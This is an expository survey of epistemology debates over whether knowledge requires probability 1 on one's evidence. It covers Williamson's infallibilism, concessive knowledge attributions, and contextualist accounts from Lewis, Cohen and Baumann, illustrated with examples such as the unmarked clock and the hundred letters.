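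Recognition doesn't explain every case. Suppose an onlooker sees white smoke coming from a chimney of the Sistine Chapel and concludes that the cardinals have elected a new Pope. She knew beforehand what the signal meant, but the probability of a new Pope given white smoke was still slightly below 1. If a disaffected Swiss Guard had let off the smoke during the voting, she would have formed the same belief, but it wouldn't have been knowledge. Since nothing like that happened, accepting the conclusion outright gives her knowledge. Williamson thinks such favourable circumstances help to make her belief knowledge without making it any more probable in advance. He says the same about drawing balls from an urn with replacement, which can sometimes let a person know that all the balls are red, provided, for instance, that she didn't draw the same ball every time.

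This answers the charge of inconsistency. It also makes probability much less useful as a guide to when somebody knows something, because the probability reaches 1 only after she knows it. Two onlookers may see the same smoke and each have a probability of 0.999 that there is a new Pope. If one accepts the conclusion and the other hesitates, the first onlooker's probability rises to 1 and the second's stays at 0.999. Williamson grants that Dunn has come very close to "an excellent question about the fine structure of updating".

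Zardini's *K ⊈ E* (2017), whose title means that not all knowledge is evidence, raises a related worry. If every inductive conclusion that a person knows becomes new evidence, she can base further conclusions on it, and Zardini argues that a series of small steps then seems to expand her evidence far beyond what is acceptable. For example, after many black draws the player might infer that the next ball will be black, add this to her evidence, and infer from the longer run that the ball after that will be black too. She could add hundreds of black draws to her evidence in this way without drawing another ball. Williamson can reply that some of these inferences don't give knowledge, but then one of them must be the first to fail. The probabilities don't help to identify it, since each inference seems slightly better supported than the one before.

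### The unmarked clock

In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson (2013) argues that people who know something can't always tell that they know it, even if knowledge always brings probability 1. He imagines someone looking across a room at a clock with a single hand and no marks on its face.

Suppose the hand can point to any of 60 evenly spaced positions, all equally likely beforehand, and the viewer can know its position only to within one step. The hand is at position 20. For all she knows, it is at 19, 20 or 21, and each of these now has probability 1/3. So she knows that the hand is at one of these three positions, and this has probability 1 on her evidence.

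If the hand were at 19, she couldn't rule out 18, and if it were at 21, she couldn't rule out 22. In either case, she wouldn't know that it was between 19 and 21. She knows this only if the hand is at exactly 20, which has a probability of 1/3 on her evidence. So she knows it even though, on her evidence, there is a 2/3 probability that she doesn't.

Weaker claims about the hand do better, as the same calculation shows.

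| Claim about the hand | Probability of the claim | Positions at which she would know it | Probability that she knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is between 19 and 21 | 1 | 20 | 1/3 |
| It is between 18 and 21 | 1 | 19, 20 | 2/3 |
| It is between 18 and 22 | 1 | 19, 20, 21 | 1 |

If the viewer can know the position to within h steps, the most precise thing she knows leaves 2h + 1 positions open, and the probability that she knows it is 1/(2h + 1). With h = 5 this is 1/11. If we divide the dial more finely and her eyesight stays the same, h grows and the probability approaches 0.

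A stricter standard for knowledge wouldn't avoid this result, because it would increase h. The result also holds if evidence is something other than knowledge, so long as the evidence leaves more than one position open. The model is artificial in assuming that the viewer has no doubt about how good her eyesight is. Williamson argues that if she is equally likely to be overestimating or underestimating it, the probability that she knows the most precise thing she does know is still at most 1/2.

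If the historian knows each of the 500 claims she has checked, then each has probability 1 on her evidence, and so does their conjunction, so there are no small risks to add up. It still seems wrong to say that she knows the book has no errors. Williamson suggests that such judgments may come from overlooking cases like the clock, in which a person knows something although it is very improbable on her evidence that she knows it.

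Kelp and colleagues count it in favour of the probability-1 view that it keeps multi-premise closure, whereas a fallibilist who lets small risks accumulate has to give up the principle. Jessica Brown, in a 2018 book defending fallibilism, answers that closure fails anyway. In her example, you deduce a conclusion from premises you know, but a reliable informant mistakenly convinces you that a drug has impaired your reasoning. You still know the premises, but you no longer know the conclusion. Kelp and colleagues reply that this calls only for an exception to the principle where a person has reason to distrust the deduction. That seems right, and the exception does not help a fallibilist who lets small risks accumulate.

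### Does the view lead to scepticism?

Dodd (2007), in *Why Williamson Should Be a Sceptic*, grants that Williamson can account for knowledge gained by perception. But Dodd argues that if everything we know must have probability 1, Williamson must say there are so many things we can't know that he counts as a sceptic.

Brown develops the worry for knowledge from other people's word, from inference to the best explanation and from generalising. In these cases the evidence someone would normally mention doesn't entail what she knows. Kelp and colleagues reply that, for Williamson, a person's evidence depends partly on her surroundings. A driver who sees a barn in normal countryside may have better evidence that it is a barn than a driver who sees one in an area full of barn façades, even if the two barns look the same. Another person's word may not entail what we learn from it on its own, but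 it may do so together with a sufficiently friendly environment.

Williamson makes this point about white smoke, and it shows that he need not be a sceptic. It won't satisfy anyone who wants evidence to be something a person can produce when challenged, since the onlooker can't produce the fact that the Swiss Guard are behaving properly.

The view also implies that deceived people have worse evidence than they think. Suppose a demon makes a woman seem to see blood on a knife when there isn't any. She doesn't know that there is blood on it, so that isn't part of her evidence, and she may have no other evidence for it. The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that her belief is still much more reasonable than one she adopted on a whim. Williamson replies that a belief can also be reasonable because of the habits that produced it. The woman is relying on her eyes in the ordinary way, which normally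 gives people knowledge, and only her circumstances are bad. Kelp and colleagues think that her belief may be blameless but not justified, and that people easily confuse the two. They add that infallibilists don't have to say this, because they can define justified belief in terms of knowledge without treating them as the same thing, and some such definitions count a deceived person's belief as justified.

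### Statements that support themselves

Brown's best-known objection is that known statements would have to be evidence for themselves. In her example, an eyewitness tells Detective Morse that Burglar Bill was near the jewellery store just before the theft, and so Morse knows it. If someone asks Morse what evidence he has that Bill was there, he can't sensibly answer, "Bill was there." Brown thinks that Williamson must count this as good evidence, because otherwise he can't give the statement probability 1.

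Williamson accepts that evidence supports itself. On a standard definition, e is evidence for h if h is more probable given e than it was without e. The probability of e given e is 1, so e is evidence for itself whenever its prior probability was below 1. This seems odd, but Williamson points out that counting 0 as a number once seemed odd too. He thinks each is just the limiting case of a simple general rule.

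That justifies the definition but doesn't explain why Morse's answer is useless. Fratantonio's *No Infelicity for the Infallibilist* explains this by distinguishing evidence that supports a statement from the evidence that led someone to believe it. A person who asks for Morse's evidence wants to know what convinced him, which was the eyewitness. The probability-1 view concerns only support, so it doesn't imply that Morse based his belief on itself. Kelp and colleagues add that fallibilists face the same difficulty if they count justified beliefs as evidence. Morse's belief is justified, so these fallibilists would also have to include it in his evidence, even though he couldn't cite it.

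Fallibilists could avoid this by being more selective about what counts as evidence. Littlejohn, for instance, has proposed that evidence includes only what a person knows without inference. But Fratantonio's distinction seems enough to answer the objection about Morse. Still, "Bill was there" has probability 1 because Morse knows it, so its probability can't explain why he knows it. Williamson agrees that evidential relations can provide only part of a theory of knowledge. This differs greatly from the threshold view, which tried to explain knowledge by probability.

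### Betting on what you know

Suppose a stranger offers Maria a bet in which she wins a cent if Napoleon lost at Waterloo and loses her $300,000 house if he won. If she knows that he lost, this has probability 1 on her evidence, and the expected value of the bet is 1 × $0.01 − 0 × $300,000, or one cent. It seems that she should accept, however much she stood to lose. Climenhaga used a calculation like this to argue that knowledge requires certainty. The calculation is a problem for Williamson, because he thinks people know a great many things on which few of them would bet their houses.

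Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, distinguishes several things that the calculation treats as one. Credence, in its traditional sense, is a matter of how someone bets. Outright belief is a disposition to rely on a statement as a premise in deciding what to do. This disposition comes in degrees, and people are usually less willing to rely on a statement when more is at stake. There may be few statements, if any, that a person would rely on whatever the stakes.

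He argues that outright belief isn't just a high credence. Lottie has one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She knows that its chance of losing is 0.9999 and bets accordingly, but she cautiously forms no belief about whether it will lose. When it wins, she was not mistaken, though she would have been if she had believed that it would lose. Even a credence of 1 isn't enough for outright belief. Indira knows that someone will toss a fair coin forever, and she gives "it will land tails at least once" a credence of 1, yet she need not believe it outright. Each infinite sequence of tosses has probability 0, so if she ruled out every sequence with probability 0, she would rule out all of them.

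Evidential probability depends on what a person knows, not on how strongly she believes it. Maria can know that Napoleon lost, so it has probability 1 on her evidence. She can still believe it firmly enough to write it in an exam but not to bet her house on it.

This explains why people who know things refuse such bets, but it doesn't settle whether they are right to refuse. If Maria ought to do whatever has the best expected result on her evidence, she is still giving up a cent by refusing. Williamson's remarks about habits suggest that refusing is right because someone willing to stake her house on whatever she took herself to know would sooner or later do so when she was wrong. The habit is a bad one even if this bet would have paid. The clock example makes this answer more plausible. Williamson extends it to action, arguing that an act can be rational for someone even when it is almost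 certain on her evidence that the act isn't rational. A fallibilist can give a simpler reply, that the probability was never quite 1 and the house was worth too much to risk.

### A hundred letters

*Rational Inconsistency Against Infallibilism* offers a different kind of argument. You receive 100 letters from relatives, each reporting somebody's death, and you believe them all. A reliable informant then tells you, truthfully, that exactly one letter contains an error. The error is in fact in the last letter, which reports Alice's death.

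Littlejohn holds that you can still know what the other 99 letters report. His reason is that the informant's news may be good news about each letter. If you had expected about five errors, you would have been 95 per cent confident that any given letter was right, and now you can be 99 per cent confident. It would be strange if this cost you your knowledge. But if you keep it, the probability-1 view has an awkward consequence:

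1. You know what each of the first 99 letters reports, so each report has probability 1 on your evidence.
2. The conjunction of the 99 reports therefore also has probability 1.
3. You know that one of the 100 letters is mistaken, so that has probability 1 too.
4. Together these entail that Alice's letter is the mistaken one, so this has probability 1.

So your evidence gives Alice's death a probability of 0, although her letter seemed as trustworthy as the rest and you have learned nothing about her in particular. Littlejohn also thinks it is rational to keep believing all the letters, which would make it rational to believe something with probability 0. Rejecting multi-premise closure doesn't help, because the argument uses only the laws of probability and doesn't require you to know that Alice is alive.

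Knowing that Alice has died entails that she has, so your knowing it can't be more probable than her death. An infallibilist therefore can't explain why her death seems probable by saying that you probably *know* she has died. A statement can have probability 1 while "I know it" has a low probability, as the clock example shows, but the reverse is impossible.

Conditionalization raises another objection. Before the informant spoke, you had no more reason to suspect Alice's letter than any other, so the probability that hers was the mistaken one, given that exactly one was, should have been 1/100. Conditionalization would then give 1/100, not 1. An infallibilist could say that probabilities don't always change by conditionalization, but as *Rational Inconsistency Against Infallibilism* points out, there is no obvious reason for an exception here.

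The infallibilist has a better reply. If you already knew what the first 99 letters reported, those reports had probability 1 before the informant spoke, and any mistake had to be in Alice's letter. The conditional probability was therefore already 1, and conditionalization gives the right result. But this is still odd, because it means that your evidence already distinguished between letters you had no reason to treat differently.

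Anyone who agrees with Littlejohn about the 99 letters therefore has good reason to reject the probability-1 view. A fallibilist can say that each report has a probability of 0.99 and that this is enough for knowledge, but must then give up multi-premise closure. An infallibilist can instead disagree with Littlejohn, because Williamson's theory allows a person to lose knowledge by learning something. On this account, you lose your knowledge of all the reports when you hear the informant's news, and their probabilities fall to 0.99. The infallibilist should then also say that the judge who learns that exactly one of her many convictions was mistaken no longer knows of any particular defendant that they were guilty.

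## Why does "I know it, but it might be false" sound wrong?

If fallibilists are right, Paul can know from a postcard that his friend is in France, even though the postcard leaves some chance that he isn't. It seems Paul could then truthfully say, "I know that my friend is in France, but he might not be there." Yet this sounds like a contradiction. Philosophers call such sentences concessive knowledge attributions, because the speaker claims to know something and then concedes that he may be wrong.

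In 1996, David Lewis used the oddity of such sentences to object to fallibilism. He asked fallibilists to listen again to "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possibilities of error", and expected it to sound wrong even to those who had grown used to such claims. Philosophers agree that these sentences usually sound bad, but Dodd observes in *Confusion about Concessive Knowledge Attributions* (2010) that philosophers have used them to defend both fallibilism and infallibilism.

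### Which kind of possibility clashes with knowledge

"I know that my friend is in France, but it is logically possible that he isn't" sounds pedantic but not contradictory. "I know that he is in France, but he could have gone to Spain instead" doesn't sound contradictory either. "I know it, but it might be false" sounds wrong only when "might" expresses epistemic possibility.

If knowledge clashed with the logical possibility of error, nobody could know any matter of fact, since we can deny any matter of fact without contradiction. A clash with the epistemic possibility of error is a more specific threat to knowledge of highly probable conclusions. Suppose Paul's evidence makes it 0.999 probable that his friend is in France. If the remaining 0.001 is enough to make "he might not be there" true, and that excludes knowledge, then Paul doesn't know where his friend is.

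Some uses of "might" and "could" are hard to classify. Worsnip (2015), in *Possibly False Knowledge*, imagines a teacher who introduces scepticism by saying, "We could be brains in vats." She isn't saying that nobody knows otherwise, because that is a question she wants the class to discuss. But she means more than that it is logically possible. She wouldn't say that her students "could" have lost their hands years ago, see that they have none, and still believe that they have hands, although that is logically possible too. Worsnip concludes that there is no single category of epistemic possibility, and that how much "could" leaves open depends on the conversation.

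### Two accounts of "might"

On the most common account, "it might be that p" is true only if the speaker does not know that p is false. Paul's sentence is then always false, because if he knows that his friend is in France, "he might not be there" is false, and if he doesn't know, his claim to know is false.

Rysiew and Trent Dougherty prefer an account on which "it might be that p" is true if p has a probability above 0 on the speaker's evidence. On this account, both halves of Paul's sentence can be true if a probability of 0.999 can be enough for knowledge. Fallibilists who accept this account have to explain why a true sentence sounds like a contradiction. The two accounts agree if Williamson is right that knowledge is evidence, because whatever Paul knows then has probability 1 on his evidence and its denial has probability 0.

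An example from the philosopher Michael Huemer favours the account based on knowledge. Sam's plane has just landed, and Mary, who is late to collect him, phones to ask whether it is possible that he is still in the air. Sam says no, because he can see the ground through the window. His answer seems true, but his evidence surely leaves some tiny chance that he is mistaken. Dougherty and Rysiew leave open whether the chance must be more than negligible for "might" to be true. If it must be, Sam is right. But then Paul's sentence is also false whenever the chance that his friend has left is negligible, so they would need a different explanation of why it sounds odd in those cases.

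### Dodd's argument

Dodd's *Against Fallibilism* (2011) argues that the simplest explanation of how people talk about knowledge and possibility entails infallibilism, here the view that whatever a person knows has probability 1. Here is the central argument, as Climenhaga sets it out, applied to Paul.

1. If Paul knows that his friend is in France, it is not epistemically possible for Paul that his friend is elsewhere.
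2. If that is not epistemically possible for Paul, it has a probability of 0 on his evidence.
3. If it has a probability of 0, "my friend is in France" has a probability of 1.
4. So if Paul knows that his friend is in France, this has a probability of 1.

Step 3 follows from the axioms of probability. Dodd supports step 2 by pointing out that the same principle holds for physical possibility, since whatever is physically impossible has no physical chance of happening. The remaining step, step 1, links knowledge to possibility. If it is true, Paul's sentence is always false, which would explain why it sounds odd.

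Dodd thinks the link also explains other facts about speech. "It is raining, but it might not be" sounds bad too. Many philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know. If so, a speaker who says it is raining represents herself as knowing it, and the link implies that she contradicts this when she adds that it might not be. The link also explains why someone who thinks something is possible will agree, if asked, that for all she knows it is true.

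A sentence can sound odd without being a contradiction. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds bad, but both halves can be true at once. The American philosopher Keith DeRose proposed a test in 1991. If the two halves of a sentence contradict each other, each should entail that the other is false. It would be absurd to infer from "I don't know that it is raining" that it isn't raining. But it seems reasonable to infer from Paul's saying "he might not be in France" that Paul doesn't know that he is. This supports Dodd's first step better than the odd sound of the combination does, because it tests the inference he needs.

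Some fallibilists accept that step but deny the next. Stanley argued in 2005 that sentences like Paul's are usually false but don't express what fallibilists believe. In *A Tale of Two Fallibilists* (2012), Brueckner and Buford argue that a fallibilist with the right conception of epistemic possibility can reject one of Dodd's assumptions and still explain what people say the way he does. For example, if "impossible for Paul" means "something Paul knows to be false", it can apply to something with a probability of one in a thousand. The comparison with physical possibility then fails, because epistemic impossibility isn't a matter of probability.

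This reply has trouble with sentences that mention the probability directly. "I know that my friend is in France, but there is a small chance that he isn't" should be true on this view, but it sounds about as bad as the original. *Fallibilism and the Certainty Norm of Assertion* (Vollet 2023) includes sentences about chance among those that fallibilists have to explain.

### True but misleading

Rysiew, and later Dougherty and Rysiew, explain the oddity with the philosopher H. P. Grice's distinction between what a sentence means and what a speaker suggests by saying it. Dougherty and Rysiew, in *Clarity about Concessive Knowledge Attributions*, point out that there is nearly always some chance of error, so people seldom mention it. If Paul says that his friend might not be in France, listeners will wonder why he mentions it and assume he has some reason to doubt that his friend is there.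 Both halves of his statement may be true, but the doubt he suggests conflicts with the confidence he expressed by saying "I know".

People can usually cancel a suggestion by denying it. If someone writes in a letter of recommendation only that a candidate has wonderful handwriting, they suggest that he is a poor philosopher, but they can add without sounding odd that he is also a very talented one. Dodd objects that if "he might not be there" merely suggested ignorance, the words "I know" should cancel the suggestion in the same way. Dougherty and Rysiew answer that the cases differ because the suggestion in the letter comes from the writer's silence about philosophy. They add that a speaker sometimes does cancel the suggestion, because the conversation makes clear that he is conceding only a remote chance.

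Stoutenburg, in *Concessive Knowledge Attributions Cannot Be Explained Pragmatically*, tests the cancellation with an example. A speaker says she knows the bank will be open on her way home, but that it might close before she gets there, and then insists that she really does know it will be open. Insisting makes what she said sound worse. By contrast, someone who says "I don't like Zeke" can easily add that he doesn't dislike Zeke either.

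Brown has an example in which it sounds better to claim knowledge while conceding that you might be wrong. Alice says she knows that Charlie will be on time for the theatre. Belinda replies that aliens may have abducted him, and Alice can grant this while still claiming to know. Stoutenburg doubts that Alice is conceding anything. Alice may be treating the abduction as casually as she would treat the suggestion that Charlie was delayed by his successful proof that 1 = 0. If she took seriously the idea that Charlie's bookie had kidnapped him, it would sound contradictory for her to grant that possibility and still claim to know.

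This comparison is not quite fair, because Alice's evidence presumably gives alien abduction some tiny probability, whereas a proof that 1 = 0 is impossible. But Brown's example shows at most that people can combine "I know" with a possibility nobody takes seriously. A fallibilist who thinks a probability of 0.999 is enough for knowledge must also explain the cases where the remaining chance of error is one in a thousand.

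Vollet also objects that a doubt can matter for what someone should do without threatening what they know. In his example, John says there is a small possibility that the bank will be closed. Mary asks whether he means that he doesn't know it will be open. John can coherently answer no, it will normally be open, but he prefers to check. So suggesting that a doubt matters isn't enough to explain the clash with "I know", unless people take the doubt to be one that would destroy knowledge. And if the speaker has just claimed to know, a cooperative listener should assume that it wouldn't.

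### Worsnip on possibly false knowledge

Worsnip agrees with infallibilists that Paul's sentence is always false, but thinks people can know things that might be false. On his account, "might" ranges over the possibilities the conversation leaves open, and each assertion narrows them. When Paul says he knows his friend is in France, he rules out every possibility in which his friend is somewhere else, because nobody can know a falsehood. This makes "He might not be there" false. If Paul had known where his friend was without saying so, it could still have been true.

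In one of Worsnip's examples, somebody holding a hidden card says that the jack of hearts might be in her left hand or in her right, and that only she knows which. Similarly, a professor who has already set an exam can tell his students that Descartes may or may not be on it. If "might" depended on what the speaker knows, each speaker would be wrong to call one of the two outcomes possible. Marushak replies in *Fallibilism and Consequence* that "might" here describes what is possible for the listeners, and that this does not threaten the usual link between what a person knows and what is possible for that person.

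A better argument for Worsnip's view relies on the phrase "I think I know". Somebody is asked for the capital of South Africa and replies that he thinks he knows it is Pretoria, but that it might be Johannesburg. This sounds fine. But if the possibility of error excluded knowledge, his reply would in effect mean "I think I know that it is Pretoria, but I don't know that", which sounds terrible. DeRose finds sentences like the first reply slightly odd too, but they clearly sound much better than the second. Worsnip infers that the speaker leaves open that he does know the answer. If he does, he knows it even though, for him, it might be Johannesburg.

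Worsnip also has to explain why "It might not be Pretoria, but I know that it is" sounds bad, since the concession comes before the assertion that is supposed to make the concession false. He replies that the end of a sentence can affect how people interpret its beginning. For example, "This table is flat and has little kinks in its surface" sounds bad in either order, although a speaker could truthfully say either half on its own. The comparison is reasonable, since mentioning kinks raises the standard for "flat" whether it comes first or second.

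### Asserting only what is certain

Stanley, Petersen, Beddor and Vollet propose that people should assert only what is epistemically certain for them. On this view, when Paul says that he knows his friend is in France, he represents this as certain. When he adds that his friend might not be there, he implies that it isn't certain. Even if both halves are true, he can't properly assert them together. Knowing something doesn't require certainty on this view, but properly asserting anything does, including that one knows it.

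Beddor's *New Work for Certainty* gives everyday examples in which people separate knowledge from certainty. In one, forecasters say that "we know without certainty, but with a high degree of probability" that returns will be poor over the next ten years. This is almost exactly the combination fallibilists defend, and it sounds much better than "We know that returns will be poor, but they might be good."

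The proposal avoids the problem about cancellation, because a speaker who has broken a rule of assertion can't undo this by repeating the claim. It can also accommodate Sam on the runway, since Vollet and Beddor hold that the standard for "certain" varies with the conversation, and by ordinary standards it is certain that Sam has landed. Vollet explains why people infer ignorance from "he might not be there" by saying that the standards for certainty and knowledge coincide in ordinary conversations. John's remark about the bank is an exception, since he admits a doubt and still claims to know. Vollet's explanation accounts for DeRose's inference only if an ordinary speaker who isn't certain of something usually doesn't know it either. Fallibilists would then have to find their examples of knowledge without certainty mainly in unusual conversations.

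Many people also think the rule is too strict. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion Is Weak*, argue that assertion requires no more than belief does, and that belief requires only fairly low confidence. If they are right, the certainty rule can't explain why Paul's sentence sounds bad.

### A different logic of "might"

In classical logic, if two statements can't both be true, each entails that the other is false. So if "I know that p, but it might be that not-p" is a contradiction, "it might be that not-p" entails "I don't know that p". Marushak, in *Nonclassical Logic and Skepticism*, accepts that the sentence is a contradiction but denies that the entailment follows.

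He takes his logic from Seth Yalcin, who noticed that the same reasoning leads to absurdity even without mentioning knowledge. If "It is raining, but it might not be" is a contradiction, then by classical logic "it might not be raining" entails that it isn't raining, which nobody accepts. Yalcin therefore changed the definition of entailment. He represented a body of information as the set of possible worlds it leaves open. Such a set accepts an ordinary statement if the statement is true in every world in the set, and accepts "it might be that p" if p is true in at least one of them. One statement entails another if every set that accepts the first also accepts the second.

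Suppose the available information leaves open just two worlds. In one, Paul's friend is in France and Paul knows it. In the other, his friend has flown home, so Paul doesn't know that he is in France.

- This set accepts "Paul's friend might not be in France", because of the second world.
- It doesn't accept "Paul doesn't know that his friend is in France", because in the first world he does know.
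- A set that accepts "Paul knows that his friend is in France" can't include the second world, so it can't accept that his friend might not be there.

No non-empty set of worlds accepts both "Paul knows that his friend is in France" and "his friend might not be there", so together they are a contradiction. But the possibility of error entails only that Paul *might* lack knowledge, not that he lacks it.

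This removes one way to support the first step of Dodd's argument. Marushak allows that a sceptic could still argue for the link between knowledge and possibility without starting from the contradiction, and DeRose's test seems to provide such an argument. The logic matches classical logic for sentences without an epistemic "might", so it doesn't help answer sceptical arguments based on closure. Philosophers also dispute whether it describes entailment in ordinary language.

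Marushak's logic is also a problem for Worsnip's argument. Worsnip argued that if the man who says "Pretoria" knows the answer, he knows it even though it might be Johannesburg. On Yalcin's account, once we suppose that he knows it is Pretoria, we can no longer suppose that it might be Johannesburg. Worsnip therefore needs classical logic to conclude that there is possibly false knowledge. Marushak doesn't think this refutes fallibilism. A fallibilist who says that knowledge is compatible with the possibility of error may mean only that a person can know something whose probability on their evidence is below 1, not what people ordinarily express by "might". How people use "might" settles whether she is right only if "might" tracks that probability.

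### Reports and suppositions

All these accounts explain why the sentence sounds bad when a speaker asserts it about himself. They differ more about other cases, such as reports of what somebody else knows and sentences that follow "suppose", which the speaker doesn't assert.

| Sentence | How it sounds | "Might" depends on the speaker's knowledge | True but misleading | Certainty rule | Worsnip and Marushak |
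|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows that it is raining, but it might not be | Bad | Improper to assert | Misleading | Improper to assert | Contradictory |
| It is raining, but it might not be | Bad | Improper to assert | Misleading, though Vollet disagrees | Improper to assert | Contradictory |
| Suppose that it is raining, but it might not be | Bad | Should sound fine | Should sound fine | Should sound fine | Contradictory |
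| I think I know that it is raining, but it might not be | Fine | Should sound bad | Fine | Fine | Fine |

If "might" depends on the speaker's knowledge, "She knows that it is raining, but it might not be" can be true, because she may know something that the speaker doesn't. Defenders of this account have to say that the speaker still shouldn't assert it, because he would be implying that it is raining while admitting that he doesn't know that. Worsnip finds it strange to call the first-person sentence false and this one merely improper, when both sound bad in the same way. Dougherty and Rysiew can treat the two alike, because anyone who says that she knows it is raining also expresses his own confidence that it is.

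Sentences with "suppose" are harder for most of the accounts to explain. "Suppose that it is raining, but I don't know it" makes sense, which is why philosophers think that asserting "It is raining, but I don't know it" is merely improper. "Suppose that it is raining, but it might not be" still sounds wrong, even though rules about assertion don't apply to it and the speaker isn't suggesting that he has doubts. Worsnip can explain this if supposing something narrows the possibilities as asserting it does, and Yalcin's logic explains it directly.

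This is also a problem for *Epistemic Possibility, Concessive Knowledge Attributions, and Fallibilism* (Davis 2023), which defends the view that Paul's sentence is a contradiction. Davis rejects both the idea that the contradiction is only a misleading suggestion and the idea that assertions change what "might" ranges over. He allows that a person's basis for knowing something need not entail it, but holds that what she knows must be epistemically certain. He thinks the sentence about knowledge is different from "It is raining, but it might not be", whose oddity he attributes to norms of assertion. But the rain sentence still sounds odd after "suppose", when nobody is asserting it, so the two sentences seem more likely to sound bad for the same reason. That reason would have to do with treating something as settled and then as open, and "know" would contribute to it only because whatever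 people know is true.

This explanation is weakest for Lewis's own sentence, "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possibilities of error", which doesn't contain "might" or specify what he knows. An account of "might" explains why that sentence sounds odd only if people hear "possibilities of error" the way they hear "might". Lewis kept the requirement that a knower's evidence eliminate every possibility of error, except those that the people discussing the knower are properly ignoring.

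## Does the answer depend on the conversation or on what is at stake?

Some philosophers think a probability of 0.999 is enough for knowledge on some occasions and not on others, even with the same evidence. Contextualists hold that this depends on the conversation in which someone says that a person knows. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment hold that it depends on what the person herself stands to lose by being wrong.

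The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007) emphasises that contextualism is a view about sentences. Two people who say "I'm hungry" make different claims with the same words. Contextualists think that two people who say "Paul knows that his friend is in France" can also make different claims, because the standard for "knows" varies between conversations. One speaker may then be right to say that Paul knows and another right to say that he doesn't.

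### What people may ignore

Lewis (1996) worked out the best-known version in *Elusive knowledge*. On his definition, a person knows that p if and only if her evidence rules out every possibility in which p is false, except those that "we are properly ignoring", where "we" are the people talking about her. Her evidence rules out a possibility if her perceptual experience and memories would have been different in it. Paul remembers reading a postcard, so his evidence rules out the possibility that no card came. It doesn't rule out the possibility that his friend posted the card and flew home last night, since Paul would then have the same memories. Whether he knows depends on whether the people discussing him may ignore that possibility.

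Lewis compared this with someone who says that every glass is empty, so it is time for another round. The speaker means the glasses on the table and ignores all the others in the world. Lewis also gave rules that limit what people may ignore.

| Rule | What it forbids or allows |
|---|---|
| Actuality | We may never ignore what is actually the case. |
| Belief | We may not ignore a possibility that the person believes, or ought to believe, to a high enough degree. |
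| Resemblance | We may not ignore a possibility that strikingly resembles one that another rule forbids us to ignore. |
| Reliability | We may usually ignore failures of perception, memory and testimony. |
| Method | We may usually assume that a sample is representative and that the best explanation is true. |
| Conservatism | We may usually ignore what people around us normally ignore. |
| Attention | If we are attending to a possibility, we are not ignoring it. |

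Rosa's friend really has flown home, so nobody may ignore that possibility, and Rosa doesn't know that her friend is in France. Paul can know that his friend is in France, because his friend is still there and people may usually trust a postcard. In a lottery, one ticket actually wins, and any other ticket's winning would resemble that outcome, so nobody may ignore the possibility that a given ticket will win, however improbable it is. Ines, who read the village paper, could be wrong only if the paper had misprinted the number, and people may usually ignore failures of testimony. The rules therefore give the usual verdict on both women, which no threshold of probability could do.

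Lewis's rules need an awkward exception, however. Any possibility that Paul's evidence leaves open resembles reality in at least one way, because Paul has the same evidence in both. If that resemblance counted, people could never properly ignore the possibility that a demon was deceiving him. Lewis excluded this resemblance but admitted that he didn't know how to do so without an ad hoc exception. The rules therefore rely partly on prior judgments about who knows what.

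Lewis also allowed the stakes to matter. When a mistake would be disastrous, people may not be entitled to ignore a possibility even if they think it unlikely. Jurors know that the accused is guilty only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. They may still ignore the possibility that an extremely well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, unless, for example, the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer.

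### Raising a doubt

Suppose somebody remarks that Paul's friend may have flown home. The people in the conversation are no longer ignoring that possibility, and Paul's evidence doesn't rule it out. By the Rule of Attention, "Paul knows that his friend is in France" is now false in that conversation, though neither Paul nor his evidence has changed. Once they have moved on to other things, they can again truly say that he knows. Lewis thought this explained why sceptical arguments seem irresistible while people are considering them. It would also explain why "I know it, but it might be false" sounds wrong, since the speaker draws attention to a possibility that he must ignore in order to know.

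The rule lets Lewis keep closure. In his example, Bill spends all his spare cash on gambling, including lottery tickets. People who pity Bill can truly say they know he will never be rich. It follows that he won't win the lottery, and they know that too as long as nobody mentions the possibility of a win. When somebody does, they attend to that possibility and no longer count as knowing either thing. On this view, the safari puzzle arises only because the standard for knowing changes partway through the argument.

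If knowledge can be lost this easily, odd consequences follow. Lewis accepted that someone who is always thinking up remote possibilities of error "would have known more, had he been less imaginative", at least when the people discussing him know what he is thinking. A defence lawyer could apparently stop jurors from knowing that the accused is guilty just by mentioning the dog. Lewis replied that the jurors might try to ignore the suggestion, and that while they were trying there might be no definite answer to whether they knew.

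A fallibilist could change the definition to exclude any possibility that people *could* properly have ignored, whether or not somebody has mentioned it. Lewis called this a standoff, because his rule is meant to explain why sceptical arguments are hard to resist, and people who find them easy to resist don't need it. Michael Blome-Tillman's amendment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seems better than either version. He proposed that people may not ignore a possibility that is compatible with what they take for granted in the conversation. Jurors can then listen to the lawyer, still take for granted that no dog fired the gun, and know that the accused is guilty.

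### Cohen and Baumann on lotteries

Stewart Cohen, another contextualist, thinks that a person knows something only if her justification is good enough by the standard of the conversation. The standard rises when a chance of error becomes salient, meaning that people notice it and take it seriously. *Lotteries and Contexts* (Baumann 2004) applies Cohen's theory to a man named Stewart who will never be a multi-millionaire. When people are thinking about Stewart's income, the standard is modest, and he knows that he will never be a multi-millionaire. When they start thinking about his lottery ticket, his chance of winning becomes salient, and the standard rises too high for him to know that he will lose.

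Baumann doubts that salience can have this effect. He imagines a lottery in which winning is less likely than the world ending by entropy within five minutes. Pointing out the chance of winning would hardly show that Stewart doesn't know he will lose. In the newspaper case, he adds, people can keep the paper's error rate in mind and still say that a reader knows he has lost, though they deny that he knew it from the odds alone. Lewis's rules give this verdict only if nobody thinks about misprints, because otherwise the Rule of Attention implies that the reader doesn't know either.

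Baumann's other objection is that Cohen, though a fallibilist, could hardly ever give an example of fallible knowledge. If Cohen says that Paul knows where his friend is although there is a one in a thousand chance of error, he makes that chance salient, and the claim becomes false. People often think about their own fallibility in ordinary conversations, and it would be surprising if they lost their knowledge whenever they did.

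In Baumann's own theory, people sometimes apply a stricter sense of "know", on which a person can know something only if she could have been better or worse placed to know it. Someone who has looked in the fridge is better placed to know that it contains milk than someone who merely assumes so. The historian could have had better or worse evidence for each claim in her book. But Baumann thinks a lottery player who understands the odds can do nothing to improve or worsen her position, so in this stricter sense she can't know that she will lose. When people apply a looser standard, for example when they tell a friend with a lottery ticket not to cancel his summer plans, they can truly say he knows he won't win.

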